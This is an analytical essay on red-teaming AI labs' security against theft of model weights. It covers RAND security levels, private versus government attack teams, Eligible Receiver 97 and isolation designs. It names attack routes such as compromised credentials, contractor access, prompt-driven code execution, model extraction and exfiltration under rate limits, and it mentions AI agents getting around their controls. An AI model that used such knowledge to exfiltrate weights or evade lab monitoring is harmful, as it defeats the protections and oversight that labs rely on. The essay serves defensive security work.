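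That objection would be reasonable if the control team had helped only because time was running out. So before the exercise starts, the lab needs to decide which kinds of help represent something the attacker has and which only save time. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide after seeing the result.

Finally, RAND wants the team to pay special attention to the interface through which staff use the weights and the system that authenticates those staff. At SL3 nobody should be able to read the weights freely, except perhaps on an isolated network. One of RAND's suggestions is a server that lets researchers run any code they like but limits how much data comes out. Its example limits are 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher and 50 accounts in total.

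Under those limits, one researcher would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, and an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months. RAND also warns that a thief might settle for part of a model or a lower-precision copy. It advises labs to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller, which would cut the 20 months to two months or less. A red team would therefore want to test how easily one person could take over several accounts, and whether anyone at the lab monitors the total data leaving through all of them.

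RAND sets a standard for judging the result, whereas the banking schemes have no pass mark. At SL3 a lab should have two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. The red team tests each layer separately, and RAND considers the lab's security to have failed if either layer fails. This applies even if the other layer would have stopped the attack, because each layer is there to stop an attacker who has a zero-day for the other.

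Two security layers that each stop 90% of attackers will together let through 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if the same flaw opens both. A red team that only tried to reach the weights, and was stopped at the second layer, might never tell the lab that the first had already failed. RAND calls for four independent layers at SL4 and eight at SL5 because it expects state attackers to have many zero-days.

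Nevo would also make the team's pay depend partly on whether it succeeds. He had heard organisations say that their red teams always got in but the defenders always caught them. This proves little if nobody rewarded the team for staying hidden. But a team with a bonus at stake will ask for generous privileges, so the control team has to be willing to refuse some of them.

### What OpenAI has promised, reported and published

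A lab can promise outside testing, report that a test took place, or publish what the testers found. Readers can judge the defences only from published findings, and OpenAI has published very few about its own organisation.

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI reported that it had partnered with SpecterOps, a security firm, to continuously run realistic simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production environments. This is more than a promise, since it names the firm and the parts of the company under attack. But OpenAI gave no findings and did not say whether the team was trying to reach the model weights, what kind of attacker it was imitating or what access it started with. For physical security, OpenAI promised only to work with its partners to make safeguards keep pace with its AI capabilities as it expanded its infrastructure.

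SpecterOps (2026) confirms that it has worked with OpenAI, in an announcement that OpenAI had chosen it for a programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with advanced cyber skills. The announcement is vendor publicity and contains no results, but it shows how close the two companies are. This matters because OpenAI has also said that it works with SpecterOps on training material to improve its models' security skills.

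The available findings come from CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI described in some detail, but that work tested a product rather than the lab's security.

These statements establish that OpenAI has an outside team, but they omit most of the other details in RAND's description of advanced red-teaming. OpenAI may well have given SpecterOps a large budget, its source code and a set of employee accounts. It would also have good reason to keep the results private, since they would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Supporters of a requirement don't need to show that the tests were weak. They object that a lab chooses what to include in a voluntary statement, so readers can't tell a demanding test from an easy one.

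Labs have been more open to outsiders who test their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all have internal teams for safety and security tests, and that labs increasingly rely on external evaluators as well. The UK's AI Security Institute alone assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Hurel and colleagues think outsiders are needed partly because the speed of AI development and commercial pressure can give well-meaning developers blind spots.

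A lab's security engineers work under the same pressure, so the same reasoning seems to apply to them. One reason it might not is that a team attacking the lab itself may need much more dangerous access than someone who sends prompts to a model.

### Testers as a way in

The more closely a lab follows RAND's advice, the more it gives to people it doesn't employ. They receive its designs, code and working credentials, then write a report explaining how to break in. RAND notes in its own catalogue of attacks that outside auditors may have privileged access to internal networks, which an attacker could use to continue an attack.

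Plenty of evidence shows that attackers use this route. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's own vendors. According to RAND, this gave the group access to 366 companies. Attackers also target security firms. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders hid a backdoor in a supplier's software updates. Nevo described the attack as the suspected work of a Russian espionage group. About 18,000 organisations downloaded the updates, and the attackers picked out more than 200 of them for closer attention, including the security firm FireEye. RAND names FireEye among the companies a lab at SL4 could hire to check its devices for intruders.

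AI companies have had similar trouble. In 2026 unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, through a contractor's access. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but critics of outside testing worry about this same route. Incidents have also occurred in tests run with Irregular. Testers can also create an opening themselves, as seems to have happened with the web shell on the server of the infrastructure organisation in CISA's exercise.

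Under RAND's benchmarks, no third-party service may have access to the weights at SL3, and at SL4 a clear policy bars third parties from both the weights and the protected environment around them. Yet RAND also wants an outside red team that can get any access it requests. These requirements can be reconciled if the outsiders attack everything up to the boundary of the protected environment and the lab's own staff test inside it. A decoy file would also help, but it would have to be kept away from the real weights. RAND does not spell out either arrangement, so a rule that copied its benchmarks word for word would leave labs to guess how to meet both requirements.

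Hurel and colleagues give the most developed reply to the objection in a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security institute, written with support from Google. They drew on three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all. They see a stalemate in which labs restrict access out of fear for their security, which leaves evaluators without the information they need to do good work. They propose that labs grant access in degrees, with safeguards suited to each level.

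The paper distinguishes six types of access, from sending queries to a model to examining its internal workings, its training data and the computers it runs on. It rates how severe each of seven risks would be for each type of access. The risks include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists when it shouldn't. For each risk, the paper proposes technical, procedural or contractual safeguards and assigns them to the lab, the evaluator or both. The safeguards follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, setting an end date for it and assuming that an intruder is already inside.

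Hurel and colleagues wrote their principles for model evaluators. The principles are harder to apply to a team that attacks the lab, though some carry over easily. A lab could lend the testers its own laptops, let them read design documents only on its premises and have their accounts expire on the last day. Testers who are trying to get into the building don't need to see the code.

Other principles fit less well. Giving people no more access than they need sounds like the opposite of RAND's expanded access, though the lab could grant each request separately and withdraw the access once the team has finished with it. Assuming that an intruder is already inside would mean monitoring the testers' accounts as if someone had stolen them. The defenders would normally do that, but they aren't supposed to know about the exercise, so the small control team would have to do it instead.

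These safeguards can reduce the danger of one lab hiring one team. A legal requirement would create a further problem, because every leading lab would need an elite team at once and few such teams exist. Nevo said that what people in AI security commonly want most is more colleagues who understand information security. A few firms would probably test several labs each, and their staff would know the weak points of every lab they tested. For a foreign intelligence service, breaking into one such firm could be more valuable than breaking into any single lab, much as SolarWinds was a more valuable target than most of its customers.

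RAND's rule for suppliers would help. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must match the lab's own security. Taken literally, though, the rule would be very hard for a specialist firm to satisfy. A company of 50 testers could hardly employ two dozen people to guard itself, let alone the security team of about 100 that RAND expects at SL4. If the documents and tools stayed on the lab's own machines, the firm would have less to protect, but its testers would still remember what they had learned. A regulator would have to decide how much of this risk to accept, since a stricter rule on testers' security would leave fewer firms to do the work, each holding the secrets of more labs.

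## The case for having governments play the attacker

Governments already employ people who break into well-defended organisations, so one answer to the shortage of elite private teams is to have governments attack the labs instead. Supporters also think a government would do it better, because even the best private team has to guess how a foreign intelligence service would behave.

Intelligence services know more than private firms about the many state attacks that never become public, because they investigate break-ins at their own government's agencies and spy on the foreign services responsible. Private testers who once worked for an intelligence service can't put any classified knowledge they remember into a scenario for a client who isn't cleared to see it. A government team can lawfully use that knowledge, as long as it controls who sees the results.

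A government team may also start with better tools, since an intelligence service may already hold zero-days that a hired team would have to find or buy. A state can authorise its staff to do things that a contract can't make legal for a company, such as intercepting communications. It would still need legal authority to use such methods against a domestic firm.

Of these advantages, knowledge is the easiest to lend to someone else. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, and want governments to share classified intelligence about threats with the labs. They argue that labs face threats from states that no single company can handle. If officials briefed a private team with the right clearances, a lab could get part of the benefit without letting the government into its systems. The same experts ranked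 written specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities. (Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to labs, and they disclose that the firm could profit from such specifications.)

Classified knowledge also doesn't fully prevent mirror-imaging. An American team that has read about foreign services' methods but spent years practising American ones may try a technical attack where a foreign service would recruit an employee. It should still do better than a team with neither the classified knowledge nor the experience.

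### A proposal for intelligence teams to attack labs

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that the US government fund regular exercises of this kind. Its main concern is tampering, in which an attacker secretly changes a model so that it works badly or serves the attacker's interests. The attacker usually gets into the lab's infrastructure first, through the network, stolen credentials or an insider, and then interferes with the model's development. People who are good at getting in typically know too little about machine learning to tamper with a model, and machine-learning specialists may lack the skills of a state's hackers.

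Banerjee and Aarne would therefore split the exercise in two. Teams from the US intelligence community would try to break into the lab's training data stores, computing clusters and development systems. Private machine-learning security firms would receive various levels of access and try to corrupt a model. The firms would work on test equipment, because an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars of computing.

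The intelligence teams get the first job because federal agencies have decades of experience countering foreign intelligence services and insiders. Banerjee and Aarne think the labs' own security teams are talented but short of resources, and work for companies under pressure to develop models quickly.

A thief and a saboteur would get into a lab in much the same way, so the intelligence teams' half of the exercise would also help against theft. But the proposal doesn't name the model weights or research secrets as targets. A lab worried about theft would have to add them, and would also want to know whether anyone noticed data leaving, which matters much less for sabotage.

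The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year it could become compulsory for labs that the government has designated as critical infrastructure or that hold federal contracts above a certain value. A lab that lost its federal contracts could then drop out, even though its weights would be just as valuable to a spy as before.

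### Eligible Receiver

Banerjee and Aarne's precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a June 1997 exercise in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, attacked the American military's computers. Kenneth Minihan, who ran the NSA, wanted to show sceptical Pentagon officials how exposed they were. According to the podcast Malicious Life, he gave the defenders no notice, arranged legal cover for the attackers, and let only a small group know about the exercise. It was kept so secret that the NSA investigated the red team's own lawyer for possible espionage after a colleague noticed his odd hours and encrypted phone.

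The red team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, who wanted to force the United States to change its policies towards those countries. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), a study of declassified documents for the National Security Archive at George Washington University, describes three parts of the exercise. The first was an attack on power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities. The second was an attack on military communications, first at US Pacific Command and then at the Pentagon. The third was physical, and the public did not know about it until 2018. Participants playing North Korean special forces hijacked a ship at sea, and the script included hostages at satellite-tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii.

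The team used off-the-shelf equipment and hacking tools that anyone could find on the internet. Accounts differ on how far it got. SC Magazine, relaying an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan, says the team got into the National Military Command Center on the first day and the Defense Department's entire network within four. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* claims less. It says the team took control of computers at Pacific Command, and that the attacks on the power grid and emergency lines were a tabletop game that supplied the story. Martelle writes that the team also showed it could compromise civilian networks. The accounts agree that it got into military computers within days. Kaplan attributes this to many of the computers having very simple passwords or none at all. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said afterwards that it had used only about 30 percent of what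 it could have.

The exercise led the department to set up its first joint command for defending its networks in December 1998. After several reorganisations, that command became part of today's US Cyber Command. The exercise also sped up plans for a scale of alert levels for attacks on computers, and it prompted the department to appoint a chief information officer, according to E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*. Herb Lin, a cyber-policy scholar at Stanford, told E&E News that the exercise got the attention of many people who would otherwise not have noticed.

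Eligible Receiver didn't lead to quick repairs, though. Within months, intruders broke into military networks in a real incident that the Department of Defense named Solar Sunrise. According to briefing slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the incident confirmed what the exercise had found, legal questions were still unresolved, and the military still had no effective warning system. Because the new command came after both the exercise and Solar Sunrise, it is hard to say how much of the later reform the exercise caused by itself. The department's own slides on the exercise, *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, include plans to use red teams in its commanders' exercises and to check that solutions to the problems worked.

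Eligible Receiver is a limited precedent for government testing of AI labs. The NSA didn't use secret tools, and a competent private team could probably have guessed the same passwords. The NSA's advantages were permission to attack without warning and enough standing that generals had to take the result seriously. It was also testing its own department, whose leaders could order repairs. A lab's managers can refuse the exercise, or allow it and leave the problems it finds unfixed.

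### What the US government has approved so far

The closest thing to an official programme is one clause in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump directed the NSA, the Director of National Intelligence and the departments of War (the former Defense Department) and Energy to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days to help secure the most advanced American AI. That deadline passed in early October. The partnerships "may include" joint AI red-team exercises, along with shared intelligence, help vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security at data centres.

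Trump didn't define these exercises. They could be attacks on a lab, since most of the other items in the list concern a lab's own defences, but "AI red-team exercise" is also the usual name for prompting a model to misbehave. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, interprets the partnerships as voluntary. The partnerships also depend on funding from Congress. The memorandum therefore allows the NSA to attack a lab that consents, but doesn't commit anyone to it.

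Other American measures deal with what models can do. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. It also lets labs give the government early access to qualifying models for up to 30 days. According to the ExecutiveGov article *Tim Kosiba*, the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency was discussing early access with developers and wanted "access to all the models", but he didn't say whether any lab had started taking part.

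CAISI, by contrast, is already testing models. According to Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and had new agreements to examine the three companies' models before release. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that CAISI had far fewer staff and far less computing power than the big technology companies. A team that also attacked labs would need more people and different skills.

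Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 to make government review compulsory, and the bill was before two House committees by mid-month. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, labs would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and a lab would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. Reviewers would look for abilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

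MeriTalk's description does not include the NSA trying to steal the model, but Gottheimer's reasoning would extend to that job. He says that outside testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, and both limitations would apply to a private team trying to imitate a foreign intelligence service.

In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get around their controls during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These practices help a lab deal with a problem that is already inside it. If officials wanted to attack a lab from outside, they could use CISA's existing method for testing critical-infrastructure organisations that request it.

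### Keeping methods secret

If an agency knows of a software flaw that nobody else does, it has good reason not to use it in an exercise. The lab's logs might record the attack, and the replay afterwards is supposed to show the defenders exactly what happened. Once they understood the flaw, they would want the software's maker to fix it, and the agency could no longer use it abroad. So the team might not use its best tools, as the NSA's team did not in 1997, and the lab would get attackers not much better equipped than the ones it could have hired.

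One way round this is to use the cards Nevo suggested, each of which lets a red team declare that it has got past a particular system. An agency that knew a foreign service could defeat a certain login system could give the team a card for it without describing the flaw. The lab would learn whether its next layer of defence held. It would have to trust the agency that the card was realistic, and it wouldn't learn how to repair the first layer, but it could still act on the result by adding another layer.

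A private team could use that card just as well. This is part of the appeal of the British arrangement for banks, in which officials oversee the test and private firms carry it out. In an AI version, intelligence officers could choose the adversary and the number of cards, and a hired team could carry out the break-in. The government would then contribute what it knows about foreign intelligence services, and nobody would have to use a secret tool on a company's network. The lab would lose any benefit from the state's special powers, such as interception, because the test would still have to assume them.

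### What the state learns about the lab

A lab that hesitates to show its weak points to a private firm has more reason to hesitate with a government that is also a customer and a possible regulator. If the lab and the government fall out after an exercise, the government will still know how to break into the lab's systems. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use of its models made this worry more concrete.

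The June memorandum does little to reassure a lab with this worry. Trump told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing intelligence about threats. A lab in dispute with the government might therefore keep a testing arrangement, but only as long as an official kept renewing the exception.

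Inviting the NSA to test a lab would save it months of work and give it a lawful reason to be there, although it could probably get in uninvited if it is as capable as supporters of government testing believe. A government also has easier ways to put pressure on a company than hacking it, such as laws, courts and contracts. The exercise agreement could forbid any other use of what the team learned, require the team to delete its data, and keep the full report on the lab's premises. The lab couldn't check whether the testers had obeyed the first two rules, so it might prefer a civilian agency such as CISA, but it would then give up some of the intelligence knowledge that was the reason for asking a government.

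### Labs in other countries

An American programme would mostly protect American labs, although the harm from a stolen model doesn't depend on where its developer is based. According to Politico's sources, whose account Semafor's *View* repeats, the White House's vetting of models' cyber risks would cover only US developers' top products. Attack exercises would probably have a similar limit, because a French lab has little reason to let the NSA test its security and a Chinese lab has none.

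Each government could test its own labs, and allies with large intelligence services could help those with small ones. The European banking scheme shows that countries can agree on common rules for such tests. The attackers' skill would still vary, as would how much of a lab they could test. An American lab may have researchers in London and a data centre in another country, where an NSA team would presumably need the local government's permission as well as the lab's.

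### Government networks are themselves targets

On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China were likely behind several recent breaches of US government systems. According to Inquisitr's summary of the report, *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), officials were quite confident that China-linked hackers had broken into a system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. The *Times* also reported a breach of the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database. Officials and experts said that the attackers had used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released for defensive work and that hackers had adapted. Another summary, Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, adds that it was unclear how serious the breaches were, and that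 Artex typically tries known, unpatched flaws.

This counts against having the government hold a detailed account of how to break into each leading lab. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of their exercises to keep them from guiding adversaries, and would share only anonymised lessons among the companies. Classification would help, since the system the CIA used was unclassified and its loss is weak evidence of how well the agencies guard their classified networks. But one government would still hold all the reports, and a single break-in or disloyal official could expose several labs at once.

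Using private testers is risky too, because spies also target security firms, as the SolarWinds hack showed. An intelligence agency can probably protect its secrets better than a small testing firm, though it is also a more valuable target. With either kind of tester, the lab could keep the only full report and send officials a redacted version, as European banks do.

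## The case for architecture and controls before testing

Supporters of private red teams and supporters of government ones both want a team to attack the labs soon. Others think a lab should first spend its money on giving attackers fewer ways in, because testing can find flaws but can't prove that none remain.

Organisations often already know about their worst weaknesses. *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, a set of US government course slides, advises that red-teaming may not be the best choice when the security problems are already clear, or when a compliance check would be enough. The Advanced Cyber Security Center's *Beyond Compliance* (2020), a guide for companies, puts "basic fundamentals first". It recommends that a company be scanning for flaws and fixing them, and that its defenders have rehearsed their response to a break-in, before it sets up red-team exercises. A routine scan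 should have found the unpatched server at the federal agency CISA tested, without an eight-month exercise.

The leading labs may be in a similar position with respect to states. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the *Financial Times* cited two unnamed people in putting OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and Reuters couldn't confirm the report. If that assessment is right, a red team that imitated a leading state group well would probably get in, and much of its findings would repeat what RAND published in 2024.

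### How much one test changes

The rest of the case is mostly arithmetic, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose a lab has ten independent attack paths to the weights. A red team finds each path with probability 0.3, and the lab closes every path the team finds. A real attacker then finds each remaining path with probability 0.5.

Without the test, the attacker has a 0.5 chance of finding each of the ten paths and fails only if it misses them all, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 percent. With the test, each path has a 0.7 chance of staying open, and the attacker has a 0.5 chance of finding it if it does, so the attacker can use any given path with probability 0.35. It still succeeds with probability 1 − 0.65^10, or 98.7 percent. The red team finds three paths on average, but this lowers the attacker's chance of success by only about 1.2 percentage points.

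If the lab had first redesigned its systems so that only two paths remained, the attacker's chance would have fallen from 99.9 percent to 75 percent before any testing, and the same test would then have cut it to 58 percent. For a single test of the original ten paths to match the redesign alone, the red team would have to find each path with probability 0.74 instead of 0.3.

| Paths at the start | Attacker's chance with no test | After one test | After five tests |
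|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% | 36% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 16% |

The last column assumes that each test finds 30 percent of the remaining paths and that nobody opens a new one in the meantime. Under these assumptions, testing eventually works, but the ten-path lab needs five rounds to get where the two-path lab gets with one.

A lab probably starts with many paths open to attackers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk by Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, lists things a lab has to defend, including developers' machines, email and chat, training systems, code repositories, customer-facing services and all the outside software that these depend on. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which many companies worked on. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies and used them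 to reach others. *Security* (2025), a talk by Lisa Thiergart, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, concludes that a lab aiming for SL5 has to make its systems radically simpler.

But the example understates the value of testing, because it makes every path equally hard to find and treats the red team's discoveries as unrelated to the attacker's. Suppose instead that two of the ten paths are easy, with a 0.9 probability that either side finds each one, and the other eight are hard, with a probability of 0.05 each. One test then cuts the attacker's chance from 99 percent to 44 percent, since the red team usually removes the paths the attacker would have used. Real organisations seem to have some easy paths, since the team in both of CISA's exercises got in by exploiting a known flaw. So a first test may help far more than the drop from 99.9 to 98.7 percent suggests, although a scan is a cheaper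 way to find known flaws.

### What a failed attack proves

If a red team tries a few times to reach a lab's model weights and fails, that is weak evidence that a real attacker would fail too.

Suppose that the red team is as good as the attacker, that the tests are independent, and that each attack succeeds with the same unknown probability. Three failed attacks are then compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate of up to 63 percent, because at that rate three attacks would all fail about 5 percent of the time (0.37^3). The limit after *n* failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which gives 26 percent after ten. The lab would need 59 failures in a row to bring it below 5 percent. A CBEST project takes nine to twelve months on average, so 59 in sequence would take more than 40 years, whereas RAND thinks that a top state institution can run over 100 standard operations in a year.

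These assumptions are generous to the red team, which can't bribe or threaten staff as a state might. Two tests by the same people using the same methods also provide less evidence than two independent tests. On the other hand, a lab learns more from an exercise than whether the team won. If the team spends twelve weeks without getting past the first layer of defence, that is better news than if it is stopped at the last layer, but the calculation counts both results the same. This is a good reason to test each layer separately, as RAND recommends.

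Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that download AI models to check each file's cryptographic signature for signs of tampering before testing how the model behaves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports their reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is". A valid signature shows that the file matches the one its publisher signed. Much of the appeal of architecture is that it offers a lab controls of this kind, which limit what an attacker can do even if no one has anticipated the attack.

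### RAND's controls for SL3

A lab aiming for SL3 can now work from a detailed list of controls, or specific security measures. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a lab could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy measures. RAND's summary of the framework doesn't mention testing, though its 2024 benchmarks called for advanced red-teaming at the same level. NIST's catalogue lists testing as a control, CA-8, in the family for assessment, authorisation and monitoring. Other families cover areas such as access, staff and networks. Testing here is a way to check the other controls, so it makes sense to have some of them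 in place first.

NIST's penetration-testing control, CA-8, has several optional additions. One is an independent team, which STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* describes as people with no real or apparent conflict of interest in how the system is developed, operated or managed. A firm that helped run a lab's defences would presumably not qualify to test them. The other additions listed in *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, a copy of NIST's text, include red-team exercises and announced or unannounced attempts to get past a building's physical controls.

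A lab that put all 262 controls in place would still be below SL4. The list takes a year to complete and is a reasonable first use of money, but a clean audit against it would be little evidence that the lab could withstand foreign intelligence services.

### Isolation for SL5

The most detailed public design for keeping out the most capable state attackers is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to make the switch within six months of deciding to do so. The draft contains 43 controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

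Its central idea is to put the weights inside two boundaries. The outer one encloses a network that the lab uses to develop, train and run its models, with no connection to any external network, including the internet. Within that network are "weight enclaves", the only places where a computer may access the protected weights directly. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed beforehand. Researchers can't open interactive coding sessions in an enclave, but they and AI models that carry out research can try out new code elsewhere on the network.

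The rooms follow US government standards for handling secret intelligence. At least two people with security clearances must be present at all times, wireless devices are forbidden, and shielding stops anyone outside from reading the computers' electromagnetic emissions. Network traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose it.

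A hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave best shows the reasoning. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to prevent theft of the weights even if every alarm fails. They leave the number open, but if a lab wanted the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least ten years, the limit would be about 3 kilobytes a second for the whole enclave, or roughly 500 words of plain text. An attacker with a zero-day for every piece of software inside would still have to wait, though the wait would fall to one year if a copy a tenth of the size were enough, as RAND warns it might be.

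A limit that low would rule out serving millions of customers from the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly thinking of a lab whose AI systems are close to doing research on their own, so that it gets more of a model's value from internal use. Isolation also protects weights better than research secrets, because the limit would not stop an idea of a few sentences, which could leave in under a second. For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle, meaning that each person has only the knowledge they need. Thiergart warned in her talk that the extreme form common in secret government programmes would reduce labs' productivity too much.

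RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an even stricter design, for data centers that only run finished models. It uses hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and it leaves out every feature the data center doesn't need. For the most important components, it relies on formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design does what its specification says. Unlike red-teaming, a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, but it applies only to what is in the specification, which normally wouldn't include a technician who takes a bribe.

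RAND says stakeholders could build these centres today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it thought nobody could yet achieve SL5. The trade-off is limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but it would not suit the clusters where researchers train new models.

Those clusters still need hardware that doesn't exist. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even from the computer the chips are plugged into, and they note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on that computer's processor. Chip makers have to build such features into their designs years ahead. Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said the estimate wasn't well calibrated. A lab that waited to finish its architecture before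 doing any testing could easily go without testing until 2028 and spend a very large sum on defences that nobody had attacked.

### Why controls on paper aren't enough

In the ten-path example, the lab cuts ten paths to two by redesigning its systems, but it can only remove the paths it knows about. The worst finding in the invented exercise was a nightly copy of the weights that an engineer had forgotten, and no redesign would have dealt with it unless someone had found it first.

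The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards don't sufficiently cover access to checkpoints, the versions of a large model saved during training so that work can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. The paper adds that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate computing may not be feasible at the volume of traffic in an AI data centre. A lab could therefore have a monitoring control on record that can't keep up with its traffic.

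Controls can also undermine one another. Limiting an enclave's transfer speed makes it harder to steal the weights over the network, but it also means that any large transfer between enclaves has to travel on encrypted physical media. Someone then has to carry a drive holding the weights between buildings, which gives an attacker another way to steal them. Each rule is sensible on its own, but whether they are safe together depends on how staff handle the drives and keys on a busy day. The obvious way to find out is to have someone try to get hold of both a drive and its key.

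Someone also has to confirm that the controls are in place. Under the draft SL5 standard, the lab's own chief security officer or site manager certifies its secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification. NIST describes a partial remedy in its text on red-team exercises, which can assess whether controls are effective under realistic conditions. Embrace The Red's *Illusion of Control*, an essay by a red-teamer, goes further and places organisations that mainly invest in prevention at only the second level of a maturity scale.

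### Where the two views agree

Hardly anyone who works on this wants only security controls or only red-teaming. RAND's original list of urgent measures included third-party red-teaming alongside keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hardening the interfaces through which staff use them. Nevo supports red-teaming and also proposed a national programme of hardware, software, personnel and facility security in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Thiergart suggested that government support for higher security could include red-teaming by the intelligence community.

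The draft SL5 standard has no red-team control, mostly because it covers only measures with long lead times. It does require labs to test regularly whether data can get out, and to check a sample of AI chips before accepting them. The full version is due to build on existing government baselines, including FedRAMP High, a set of requirements for cloud services. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5*, FedRAMP High already includes red-team exercises.

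The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study gave a similar picture. When they ranked priorities by importance, hardware protection for running models came fourth, a tamper-proof module for weights eighth and formal verification ninth. Specifications for red-teaming weren't in the top ten, although they came second for cost-effectiveness. This suggests that the experts see better testing as a cheap gain and expect more protection, at greater expense, from architecture. (The ranking concerns written specifications, so it is only indirect evidence about the value of the tests themselves.)

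Whether to build or test first remains in dispute, and long lead times complicate the advice to build first. A lab can correct a bad access rule in an afternoon, but it may wait years for a new chip or a rebuilt data centre. It would do well to have someone attack a prototype enclave, containing random numbers instead of the model weights, before it commits to the design.

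## How closely a hired team can imitate a state

Attacking a prototype enclave shows a lab little about how well the enclave would withstand spies unless the attackers behave like spies. RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights. A convenient way to measure how closely a hired team can imitate a state is to check, for each vector, whether a private firm could lawfully use it on a lab that had given permission.

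The table below gives one possible sorting, which is the author's own, not RAND's. It assumes a very skilled team and a cooperative lab. A team "stands in" for an attack if the lab gives the team what the attack would have gained (an assumed breach), if the team uses a harmless imitation such as a decoy, or if the participants only talk through the attack (a tabletop exercise).

| RAND's category (number of vectors) | A hired team can carry out | It can only stand in for | It cannot test |
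|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Using flaws that have a patch; using reported flaws without a full patch; finding and using single zero-days | A ready stock of many zero-days | |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Deceiving staff; cracking passwords; using exposed passwords; widening access it already has | | |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Flaws in the system's code; flaws in its encryption or login methods | Deliberate backdoors in products or standards; secret material that defeats a protocol | |
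| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Wrong settings; extra, less secure copies; less secure ways to log in | | |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that make a system run code; extracting a model through its answers; training an imitation on those answers | Deliberate tampering with outside machine-learning components | |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reaching networks with no outside connection | Reading signals that equipment leaks; eavesdropping and wiretaps | |
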